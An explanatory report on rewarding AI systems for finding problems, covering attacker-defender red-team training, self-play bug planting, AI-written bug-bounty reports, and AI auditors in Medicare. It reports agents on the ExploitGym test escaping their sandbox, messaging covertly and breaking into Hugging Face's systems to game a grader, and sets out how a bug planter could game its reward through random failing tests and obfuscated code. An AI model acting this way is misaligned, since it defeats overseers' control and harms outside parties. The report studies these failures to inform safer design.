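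The defence of provoking failures is that testers must create rare conditions in order to study them. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 ordinary conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but the failure would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily. Perez and colleagues say one advantage of their method is that it can generate inputs that rarely occur in existing text. They also warn that failures on only a few test questions may be more common after release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out how much evidence tests provide about such rare failures. Security tests also have to contrive situations because malicious users do so on purpose.

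Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly defending different claims. The expected number of failures depends on how often a situation arises and how often the model fails in it. If a model misbehaves in 60% of trials of a scenario that comes up once in a million conversations, that scenario causes only 0.6 failures per million conversations, even though the attack success rate is 60%. A reward based on that rate doesn't depend on how rare the scenario is, so it pushes the agent towards extreme situations even if the researchers want to know about ordinary ones.

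Some researchers try to make the situations more realistic:

- *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from records of real coding sessions, because agents that must build a whole environment from scratch can produce contrived or inconsistent ones.
- *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) modifies Petri, a tool for auditing a model's conduct. Petri's agent can normally rewind a conversation and try again. The researchers removed this power, mainly so that there would be one conversation to rate for realism.
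- *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) has judges score a scenario's realism and the target's awareness of being in a test, as well as its behaviour.

OpenAI also rejects jailbreak attempts that don't resemble plausible conversations. These checks should remove the most artificial successes, but a believable scenario can still be very rare. And if realism becomes part of the reward, the agent may learn what looks realistic to the judge.

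### Training attacker and defender together

Several teams train the attacker and the defender at the same time, so that the attacker has to find something new whenever the defender improves. But the two could settle on failures that are easy to provoke and easy to fix. Suppose the attacker earned a point for each failure and the defender earned a point for each repair. If the defender kept repairing the same weakness and then losing the repair, both would earn a point each time, while a long search for a new weakness might earn them nothing.

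*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), in which one model plays both roles, uses zero-sum rewards to prevent this, as debate training does.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too simple. Their defender should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. An attacker can win by making it write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer, whether the request is harmful or harmless. They instead reward the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The total reward is no longer fixed, but the attacker and defender are separate models, each trained on its own reward. According to *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), another reason to separate them is that the two roles pull a shared model's parameters in opposite directions.

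Bullwinkel and colleagues saw something close to the feared outcome, though it came from an imbalance between the attacker and the defender, not from cooperation. When the attacker started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. On one set of difficult prompts, defenders trained this way gave harmful answers 32% of the time on average, compared with 22% when the attacker had some training first. Results varied a lot between runs.

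Liu, Jiang and colleagues show that, in theory, zero-sum training produces a defender that answers every prompt safely if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. They assume that a plain refusal always earns the defender 0 and an unsafe answer earns less. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. *MAGIC* (2026) reaches a similar result for a game in which the defender responds after seeing the attack. But "safe" here means that the reward model scores the answer as safe, so the theorem doesn't cover harm that the reward model misses. It also doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

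Three of the teams trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested it on two standard sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Study | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
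| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |

All three methods made the model safer, but the starting figures on HarmBench for the same untrained model range from 18.8% to 31.6%. That difference must come from the measurement, such as the judge or the choice of prompts, and it is larger than the improvement in the first row. Paulus and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing their own defender and the one from Liu, Jiang and colleagues with the same judge. The attack success rates on HarmBench were 4.7% and 16.8%, respectively.

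Training both sides also kept the attacks more varied. In the experiment by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks once the defender was learning too. The defender still improved when they trained it with one judge and tested it with another, so it probably hadn't just learned to score well with the first judge.

Paulus and colleagues trained a defender using a judge that compares two responses and picks the better one. On HarmBench, attacks on this defender succeeded 4.7% of the time. When the judge scored each response separately instead, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. The researchers think separate scores are easier to exploit. Their method also made another model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer fewer harmless requests (69.9%, down from 98.8%).

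OpenAI's GPT-Red is by far the largest of these projects, using about as much computation as the company spends on the main reinforcement learning for its recent models. Wallace and colleagues used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a later exercise, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time, but GPT-5.6 had been trained against this same attacker and might do worse against a different one. It resisted every attack in a set written by people. When the researchers tested it on especially strong attacks and on types of task they had kept out of its training, it resisted only about 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

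Lenient judging does not fully explain GPT-Red's successes. In a simulated competition, it broke an older model in more scenarios than human red-teamers had. OpenAI also set it against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item to sell far below cost and cancel another customer's order. People could confirm all three results without asking a judge.

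## What happens when an AI is trained to plant bugs for another to fix?

Training a model to fix bugs takes many bugs, and people produce suitable ones slowly. Several research teams have built systems in which one AI breaks working software and another, or the same one in a second role, repairs it. Training on planted bugs has made models better at fixing real ones. However, some of the bug-planting models increasingly produced odd or repetitive problems. None of the teams tested whether a model rewarded for planting bugs later plants them in ordinary work.

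Training a model to plant bugs is the most direct case of rewarding it for creating problems. The model isn't cheating, because planting them is its assigned task and everyone knows where the bugs come from.

### One model in two roles

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model at Meta to both plant bugs and fix them. The planter breaks a real program in a sandbox, and the same model, given different instructions, acts as the solver and tries to repair it. Rewards from both roles update a single set of weights. Human contractors inserted the bugs for CriticGPT, but this planter gets no help from people beyond its instructions and has to work out for itself how to run the program's tests.

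The planter submits five files, which together make up a "bug artifact":

- a patch that introduces the bug
- a patch that removes or weakens tests that would catch it
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the relevant test files
- a small program that converts the test output into a list of passes and failures

Weakening the tests imitates real life, where bugs often survive because no test covers them. The solver gets the broken program and the reverse of the patch that weakened the tests, which shows the tests its repair must pass. The researchers delete the program's edit history so the solver can't look up the original code. They also restore the original test files before grading, so the solver gains nothing by changing them.

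Before the solver starts, automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. The chosen tests must pass on the original program, and a minimum number must fail once the bug is in place. Some of those failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. The bug must also span a minimum number of files, and each changed file must contribute to the failures. The system checks this by restoring one file at a time, and it rejects the bug if no failing test then passes. These checks make it hard to fake a bug or to inflate a small one with irrelevant edits.

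When a repair fails, the half-repaired program can become a new bug for the solver to fix. Wei and colleagues call these "higher-order" bugs. They resemble ordinary programming mistakes more closely than deliberately planted bugs do, because the solver was trying to write working code.

### What the planter earns

The solver typically makes eight attempts at each bug. If s is the share that succeed, the planter earns

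- −1 if the artifact fails the checks
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Planter's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.8 |

The solver earns 1 for each successful repair and −1 for each failure, so it does better on easy bugs while the planter does better on hard ones. The planter's ideal is a bug that the solver fixes exactly once, but it can't aim that precisely. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the planter's average reward for a valid bug is

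1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term accounts for the risk that all eight attempts fail. With p at 5%, that happens 66% of the time, and the planter's average reward is −0.28. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. The formula gives about 0.26, with an average reward of 0.37, but the reward at 0.2 is nearly as high.

### What produced the gains

Wei and colleagues tested the model on two benchmarks of real software problems. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on the same programs with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The researchers estimate a standard error of about 2 points for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

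They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A model trained only to plant bugs became worse at repairing software. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one trained to do both. New bugs from a planter that keeps changing seem to help, although planting bugs may also teach the model something about how programs work.

The results also depended on the planter's instructions. When Wei and colleagues only told it to introduce bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better results by telling it to remove substantial pieces of code, and the best results by sometimes having it undo past changes from the program's edit history instead.

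The reward for difficulty, however, made almost no difference. In one run, the planter earned 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't, no matter how often the solver fixed it. The final model was nearly as good. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate based on a few attempts is too noisy for the planter to learn what makes a bug hard. If so, the reward also did little to push the planter towards the strategies they worry about in theory.

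### How a cleverer planter could win

In a game like chess, a player can keep improving by playing against itself. Wei and colleagues argue that a planter and a solver may instead stop improving, because a clever enough planter can earn its best possible reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

The planter could add a test that passes at random, with a probability it chooses. The designers could require a test to give the same result every time it runs on the same code. The planter could then calculate a pseudo-random number from the text of the code, so that each repair gets its own fixed but arbitrary result. If the designers require the original program to pass, the planter can make an exception for it. If they don't let the planter change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program itself and obfuscate the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it.

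A planter with less freedom could stick to one kind of difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the planter can make the numbers longer whenever the solver improves and never set any other kind of problem. In software, it could hide the same type of bug more deeply or combine several moderately hard bugs. If the solver fixes each of four independent bugs 70% of the time, it fixes all four only 24% of the time, which is close to the best success rate for the planter.

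This analysis is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report seeing either strategy in their experiment. They say that even a superintelligent planter might not find the random strategy if it didn't understand its own situation. Narrowing seems the more realistic danger, because a planter can start doing it just by repeating whatever earned a reward.

They suggest basing the bugs on a large and varied collection of real code, and keeping the planter close to its original instructions. They also advise against using this kind of training to improve a model's ordinary language unless the model keeps seeing human writing. In effect, they want to stop training before the planter gets too good at earning its reward. Instability limited how long their own runs could last, because with longer training the model began to produce gibberish.

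### Planters that drifted

Other teams have seen milder forms of narrowing during training. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose mathematical theorems and another to prove them. When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its theorems became long and convoluted, and more than 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that". A proof checker verified every solution, so the problems were valid, but they taught the solver little. The researchers prevented this by having another copy of the original model score each theorem for relevance and clarity.

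The closest parallel to Wei and colleagues' experiment is *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026). They trained a single model to plant and fix bugs in short Python programs, rewarding it for bugs of intermediate difficulty. The model's success at fixing realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited. Unit tests can confirm that a program is broken, but they don't measure whether a person would plausibly have introduced that bug.

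Choi and colleagues then rewarded the planter for bugs that resembled a reference set of 900, and mixed those reference bugs into the solver's training. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, with most of the gain on bugs in code written by language models. On human-written bugs the rate rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, or fewer than two of the 127 test programs. The remedy clearly helped overall, but such a small gain is weak evidence that it solves the problem for human-written bugs.

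Trying to reward usefulness directly can create a different loophole. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer when training on its problem would change the solver in much the same way as training on a reference problem. In one experiment, the proposer could see the reference theorem and learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

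### Other ways to get useful problems

Wei and colleagues adapted their reward from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model writes small programs and sets itself puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output. As proposer, the model gets a reward of 1 minus its success rate as solver, or 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. Because it writes the programs itself, it has no existing software to damage.

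Zhao and colleagues tried to exclude random programs by running each one twice and requiring the same output, but a program that gives a different answer 5% of the time would still pass about 90% of the time. As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the proposer mattered less than one might expect. Leaving it untrained lowered the average score by only 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. One of their models wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers flagged this as a safety concern, but a single remark is poor evidence of what the model would do.

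In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 either to introduce bugs deliberately or to add a new feature, and kept the cases where its changes broke existing tests. They didn't reward the model for planting bugs. The deliberate bugs were simpler, typically affecting one file, while the accidental ones affected about four.

They then used successful repairs of these bugs to train a 32-billion-parameter model that already solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding the deliberate bugs left its score at 49.9%, while adding the accidental ones raised it to 51.9%. The advantage is small, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%, after the same kind of training on accidental bugs. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can get useful bugs without rewarding a model for planting them. Accidental bugs may become scarcer as models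 improve and make fewer mistakes.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still trains the planter but changes what it is rewarded for. In a preliminary test, the solver attempted each of 63 planted bugs four times. It always failed on 47 and always succeeded on 3, which left only 13 that gave it both successes and failures to learn from. The paper therefore adds a "teacher", a stronger model that doesn't change during training. The planter is rewarded when the solver always fails but the teacher succeeds at least half the time, or when the solver sometimes succeeds but the teacher does better.

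This raised the solver's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. When Liang and colleagues ran their own version of Wei and colleagues' method, the score rose to 29.1%. That gain of 1.4 points is far below the original 7.8 points, but Liang and colleagues used a different model and started from only 101 software issues, so this isn't a failed replication.

The new reward also changed the bugs. After training, the solver fixed 24.0% of them on every attempt, up from 8.7% with an untrained planter, and the teacher's figure rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. The planter no longer benefits from making bugs as hard as possible if the teacher can't fix them either. But it could still be rewarded for random failures. If the solver and the teacher each passed half the time by chance, the teacher would do well enough for the planter to get a reward about a third of the time.

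### Does planting carry over into ordinary work?

Training a model to plant bugs could make it good at hiding them, give it a habit of planting them, or both. Wei et al. and Liang et al. warn that people could misuse the skill by asking such a model for well-hidden bugs. The habit would be worse, because the model might then plant bugs that nobody had asked for.

None of these teams tested for such a habit. The closest result is that Wei and colleagues' model got worse at repairs when it was trained only to plant bugs, but it may just have lost some of its repair skill. The higher scores after training in both roles don't settle the question either, because the benchmarks check whether a repair passes particular tests and could miss a subtle new bug elsewhere in the program.

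Training might not make planting bugs a habit. The model does it only when instructed to, and most versions of the instructions explain that the bugs will help train a bug-fixing AI. In its other role, it is rewarded only for working code. But both roles share the same weights, and the model practises concealment when planting bugs. It is told to leave no hint of what it is doing, and to delete tests rather than comment them out, which would be easier to spot.

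The risk probably depends on what the model is used for next. The earlier code-review example assumed that an agent would break a program by accident and then report the crash about once in 100,000 attempts, which gives training little to reinforce. A model that has practised planting bugs might do it far more often. If a company then rewarded that model for each problem it found and let it edit the code, training could strengthen even a weak tendency to plant bugs.

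Researchers could test this with the feature-adding task that Sonwane and colleagues used. They would compare a model trained both to plant and to fix bugs with one trained only to fix them, and count how often each breaks existing functions or weakens tests while adding a feature. They could then repeat the task with a promised reward for each bug reported, to see whether the incentive leads the first model to use its skill at planting bugs.

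Even before the answer is known, developers can take the simple precaution of training the planter and the solver as separate models and deploying only the solver. Liang and colleagues already keep the two separate, and Choi and colleagues found that the benefits of their method persisted with separate weights.

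## What have bug bounties shown now that AI writes the reports?

Software makers paid outsiders for each security flaw they found long before AI could write a report, so bug bounties show how rewarding each finding works in practice. In 2025 and 2026, people used AI to submit so many unchecked reports that some programmes stopped paying. AI also found real flaws, and by spring 2026 at least one project was getting more of them than it could comfortably handle.

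### Cheap reports, expensive checks

A bounty programme publishes which software it covers and how much it pays, usually more for more serious flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, and many programmes receive these reports through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The *maintainers*, who look after the software, try to reproduce the flaw and decide whether an attacker could use it. If so, they fix it, pay the researcher and publish a warning, usually with a number from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

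Writing a plausible report used to take enough skill and time to put off most people who hadn't found anything. A language model can write one in a minute or two, but checking it still takes people's time. Curl is a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and games consoles. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report to curl that year occupied three or four of the seven people on its security team for between 30 minutes and three hours each. One report could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

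If 15% of reports are right, the team has to check about seven to find one vulnerability, which takes between 10 and 80 hours. If 5% are right, it has to check twenty, which takes between 30 and 240 hours.

From 2019 to early 2026, curl's bounty paid a little over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. If an unchecked AI report has a one in a hundred chance of being right, it is worth about $11.50 on average to a sender who spent a few minutes on it and loses nothing if the maintainers reject it. In the payoff model, inventing a problem was worthwhile because the checker sometimes accepted false reports, but here guessing is worthwhile even if the checker never makes a mistake.

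### How curl stopped paying

In the bounty's early years, more than 15% of reports to curl were real vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2025, only about 5% were. Stenberg classed about 20% of those reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless text that an AI had obviously written. About three quarters were neither slop nor real vulnerabilities. He suspected that AI had misled many of those senders too, but couldn't prove it.

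He tried less drastic remedies first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough.

Reporters also exaggerated the severity of problems. Stenberg complained that they would "twist whatever they find" into a critical vulnerability and argue for it at length, but rarely help to fix it. According to LWN, he told an audience that "every report is labeled critical". Yet curl had not confirmed a high or critical vulnerability since October 2023.

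The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg said the aim was to remove "the incentives for submitting made up lies". The project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub's reporting system lacked features it needed, but it did not resume paying for reports.

| Period | Did curl pay? | Reports compared with 2024 | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
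|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | 1 | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than 2 times | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | 4 to 5 times | 15–16% |

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the slop was "not a problem anymore", although almost every report now involved AI. The curl project was getting twice as many reports as in 2025 and confirming at least three times the share, so it was receiving reports of real vulnerabilities at no less than six times the previous year's rate.

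The end of the bounty may not have caused this, because the platform and the AI models changed at about the same time. Reports became less frequent in the first two weeks without rewards, though some slop still arrived. Stenberg warned in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 that the move to GitHub might explain the drop. The slop didn't return when curl went back to HackerOne, so the platform was probably not the main cause.

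Better models clearly explain part of the improvement. When Stenberg informally asked other projects whether they had seen the same change, people from more than twenty said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python. It is unlikely that all of them had just stopped paying bounties. Bounties also don't always bring a surge in reports. HackerOne told Stenberg that other open-source programmes that paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase while curl's reports rose sharply.

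But some programmes that still paid kept getting mostly bad reports after the models improved. In three weeks of March 2026, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Ending payments probably helped curl, but nobody can say how much.

Real reports exhausted the maintainers too. For each one, the team has to assess the flaw, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory. In July 2026 the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month to recover. They feared a backlog, but they received only seven reports in the first week after reopening, including one confirmed low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 8 August 2026.

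### Google and other programmes

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program began in 2022 and covers software that Google gives away, such as the programming language Go. In March 2026 Google tightened the program's terms because many AI-generated reports contained hallucinated details of how to trigger a flaw or described bugs that hardly affected security. In a statement, Google asked for better proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automatic testing service. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quoted this statement but described the change more broadly, as a ban on AI-generated submissions.

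That was not enough, and from 1 October 2026 the programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the software itself. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Without a count, this is hard to compare with curl's 5%. Google still pays for security improvements to the same software through a separate programme, and it has promised an update on the halted part in early 2027.

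Several software companies fund the Internet Bug Bounty to reward people who find flaws in open-source software, and it had paid for curl's bounties. Since 2012 it had awarded more than $1.5 million, 80% for discoveries and 20% for repairs, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). Its reason for pausing in the spring of 2026 was different from curl's. AI was making discovery easier, and the program wanted to reconsider how to reward both finding and fixing. Easier discovery would be a problem even if every report were correct, since each discovery gives the maintainers more work.

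The pause ended rewards at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteers had no budget of their own. Node.js stopped paying because its sponsor stopped, not because of AI slop.

These programmes have shown in practice that rewarding each accepted report and charging nothing for rejected ones can bring in more bad reports than the checkers can handle. They have not shown that any AI model invented flaws because it wanted a bounty. People chose to send the reports, and the models may have produced false ones because someone asked them to find a vulnerability.

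### Real flaws that AI found

The maintainers who complained about slop also fixed many bugs that AI had found. In January 2026, when curl's bounty was ending, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

Many of these probably came from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. Together they had produced a list of 809 possible issues in curl, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 17 October 2025. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real problems that the team fixed, and the rest were wrong or unimportant. The maintainers still welcomed the list and kept working with the people who had sent it. A low success rate is evidently tolerable when maintainers can go through one list at their own pace and nobody is arguing for a payment.

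In December 2025, curl was about to announce three vulnerabilities, all found by AI-powered tools. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google's own agents have also found flaws that had been in code for years.

According to Stenberg, the curl team judged that a later batch of 45 AI findings contained 5 vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The success rate was therefore 11% if a programme counts only vulnerabilities, but 91% if it counts all bugs. A bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities gives the finder a reason to describe ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

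The completely wrong finding described safe code in curl as unsafe, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

### A contest that scored accuracy and repairs

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried a more careful scoring rule in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had inserted most of the flaws themselves. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, rather than just a convincing description, and the organisers' software ran that input to check.

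In the final, proving a vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a working patch earned up to 6, with fewer points for late submissions. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program. Systems could also earn a point by correctly judging whether a warning supplied by the organisers was true or false, so recognising a false alarm had some value. The organisers then multiplied a team's points by

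1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team that was right half the time kept 94% of its points. At 15%, the level of curl's better years, it would have kept 48%, and at curl's 2025 level of 5% only 19%.

This penalty is strong against a flood of bad reports but weak against occasional guessing. A team might have ten correct submissions, all worth the same, and no wrong ones. If it adds ten guesses that each have a 10% chance of being right, it can expect about eleven correct submissions out of twenty. The multiplier falls from 1 to 0.96, but the total score rises from 10 to about 10.5, so the team gains by submitting guesses that are probably wrong.

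The finalists found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The contest shows that AI systems can find and repair flaws when the scoring penalizes guesses and rewards repairs more than reports. It can't show how much the scoring contributed, because no comparable group of teams competed under a simple reward for each discovery.

### When "this cannot be done" earns nothing

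A bounty hunter who spends a week on sound code and correctly finds nothing earns nothing. OpenAI's models were in a similar position in July 2026, when the company tested them on ExploitGym. Each task in this benchmark requires an agent to turn a given software flaw into a working attack that retrieves a secret code. During the test, agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Krentsel and colleagues recounted the sandbox escape.

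OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. The agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the main causes of the incident.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a similar view in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Many of these agents were already confident that they couldn't solve their task as intended. A report saying so would have been correct and useful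 to OpenAI, but the agents had no reason to expect credit for it. EHO Musings' *Alignment and Reward Hacking (OpenAI/HuggingFace)* (2026) blames the test's design, which defined success clearly but offered no acceptable way to fail.

The agents' beliefs about the scoring mattered more than the actual scoring. They quickly worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks, but they thought the grader would also check how they had obtained the codes. Much of the later intrusion was an attempt to learn how to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the intrusion gained them no points.

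The incident is good evidence that agents can go to extreme lengths when they see no other way to score, but weaker evidence that credit for reporting a task as impossible would have prevented it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, earlier training had rewarded some of the models for probing their surroundings, and agents took up goals from one another. Nobody has repeated the test with such credit. It would also be hard to award the credit fairly, because OpenAI didn't know in advance which tasks were impossible, and an agent could avoid a hard task by claiming it was impossible.

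### People who planted problems for pay

People have planted computer problems to profit from them, though the two clearest cases did not involve a bug bounty. In one, a contractor who wrote spreadsheets for Siemens in Pennsylvania hid code in them that made them malfunction after a certain date. Siemens didn't know the cause and kept calling him in to repair them. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and was sentenced to six months in prison.

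An engineer at Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment, copied the company's data in December 2020 and then joined the team that investigated the theft. Posing as an outside hacker, he demanded nearly $2 million to return the data and reveal how he had got in. His demand resembled a bounty claim, since part of the price was for information about a weakness. A court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2023.

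Neither case involved an AI. Both men had access that bounty hunters usually lack, because most outsiders can't change a company's code. Open-source software is more exposed, since anyone can propose a change. A person could submit a subtly flawed improvement under one name and claim the bounty under another, and an AI agent with two accounts could do the same. The maintainers would have to miss the flaw when they accepted the change, and then overlook who wrote it when they traced the bug's origin, a step curl's team takes for each vulnerability.

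### Selling both the code and the review

Some companies now sell AI that writes code and AI that finds faults in it. GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex each do both. Such a company could profit from faults without anyone planting them, just by putting less effort into preventing them.

Economists call a service a *credence good* if the buyer can't judge how much of it was necessary, even afterwards. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and car repair is a standard example. The mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, and a driver whose car runs well afterwards can't tell whether it needed the new part. The seller can do unnecessary work, do too little, or charge for work they never did.

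Code review is partly a credence good. If a review tool reports a crash, the customer can run the program and see it. But few customers can tell whether a recommended rewrite was necessary, whether the review missed anything, or whether a better coding tool would have avoided the faults.

Suppose a company charges each customer $100 a month for a tool that writes code and $5 for every problem its review tool finds. The coding tool leaves 20 problems a month and the review tool finds 16, so the customer pays $180. If the company halves the number of problems the coding tool leaves, the review tool finds 8 and the customer pays $140. The company then needs 29% more customers to earn the same revenue.

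Whether a company gains from problems in its coding tool's work depends largely on how it charges. Under a flat subscription, extra problems earn the company nothing and use up its computing power, so it gains by preventing them. If it charges for computing used, rework brings in more money even without a fee for each problem. That incentive is not evidence that any company weakens its coding tool to sell reviews.

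The usual reply is that competition and reputation would punish a company that did. Customers constantly compare coding tools and can switch fairly easily, so better code might well attract the extra 29%. Competition works less well for credence goods, where buyers can't see the difference in quality.

Experiments give the reply only limited support. In a 2011 laboratory study by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, 936 people traded a credence good. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for providing too little. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. These results may not apply to software companies, which have more to lose than students in a laboratory and face expert customers.

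In a field experiment published in 2016, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Daniel Neururer took computers with the same fault to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned insurance would cover it. Something similar could happen in a large firm where the engineers who order reviews don't pay for them.

A customer can also get a second opinion from a different company's tool. In late 2025, Stenberg began having two AI reviewers check his own changes to curl, according to his *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025. Comparing their answers can expose faults that one of them missed and warnings that were unnecessary. This requires a second review, and it won't reveal a fault that both tools miss.

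## What happens when AI auditors earn more by flagging more?

A company that charges for each fault its review tool finds still needs customers willing to pay. Other auditors have the power to refuse a treatment, reclaim a payment or accuse someone of fraud, and somebody collects money for each case. Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older and disabled people, has two such programmes, and a third handled unemployment benefits in Michigan. The Michigan system made tens of thousands of false accusations, and the Medicare auditors may have flagged too much as well, but it is hard to show that the money was the reason.

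### A share of the savings

Since January 2026, a Medicare pilot in six states has required doctors to seek advance approval for certain treatments or wait for a review before Medicare pays. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers treatments the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six private technology companies review the requests using AI and clinicians. Each company is a finder, and the problem it looks for is a treatment that doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules.

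The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays the company for each refusal that stands. The formula in CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* amounts to

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − WISeR discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average Medicare paid over the previous year for visits in that state that included the treatment. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is meant to keep companies from earning money for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60–84%, and 90% for anything lower.

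Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10%. The company then earns $225 for a refusal, or $202.50 with the lowest quality score. It earns nothing for an approval, although it still has to review the request.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician, and the company bears the cost of each new review. The company earns nothing if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal, and CMS can take back a fee it has already paid. CMS also audits decisions and can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

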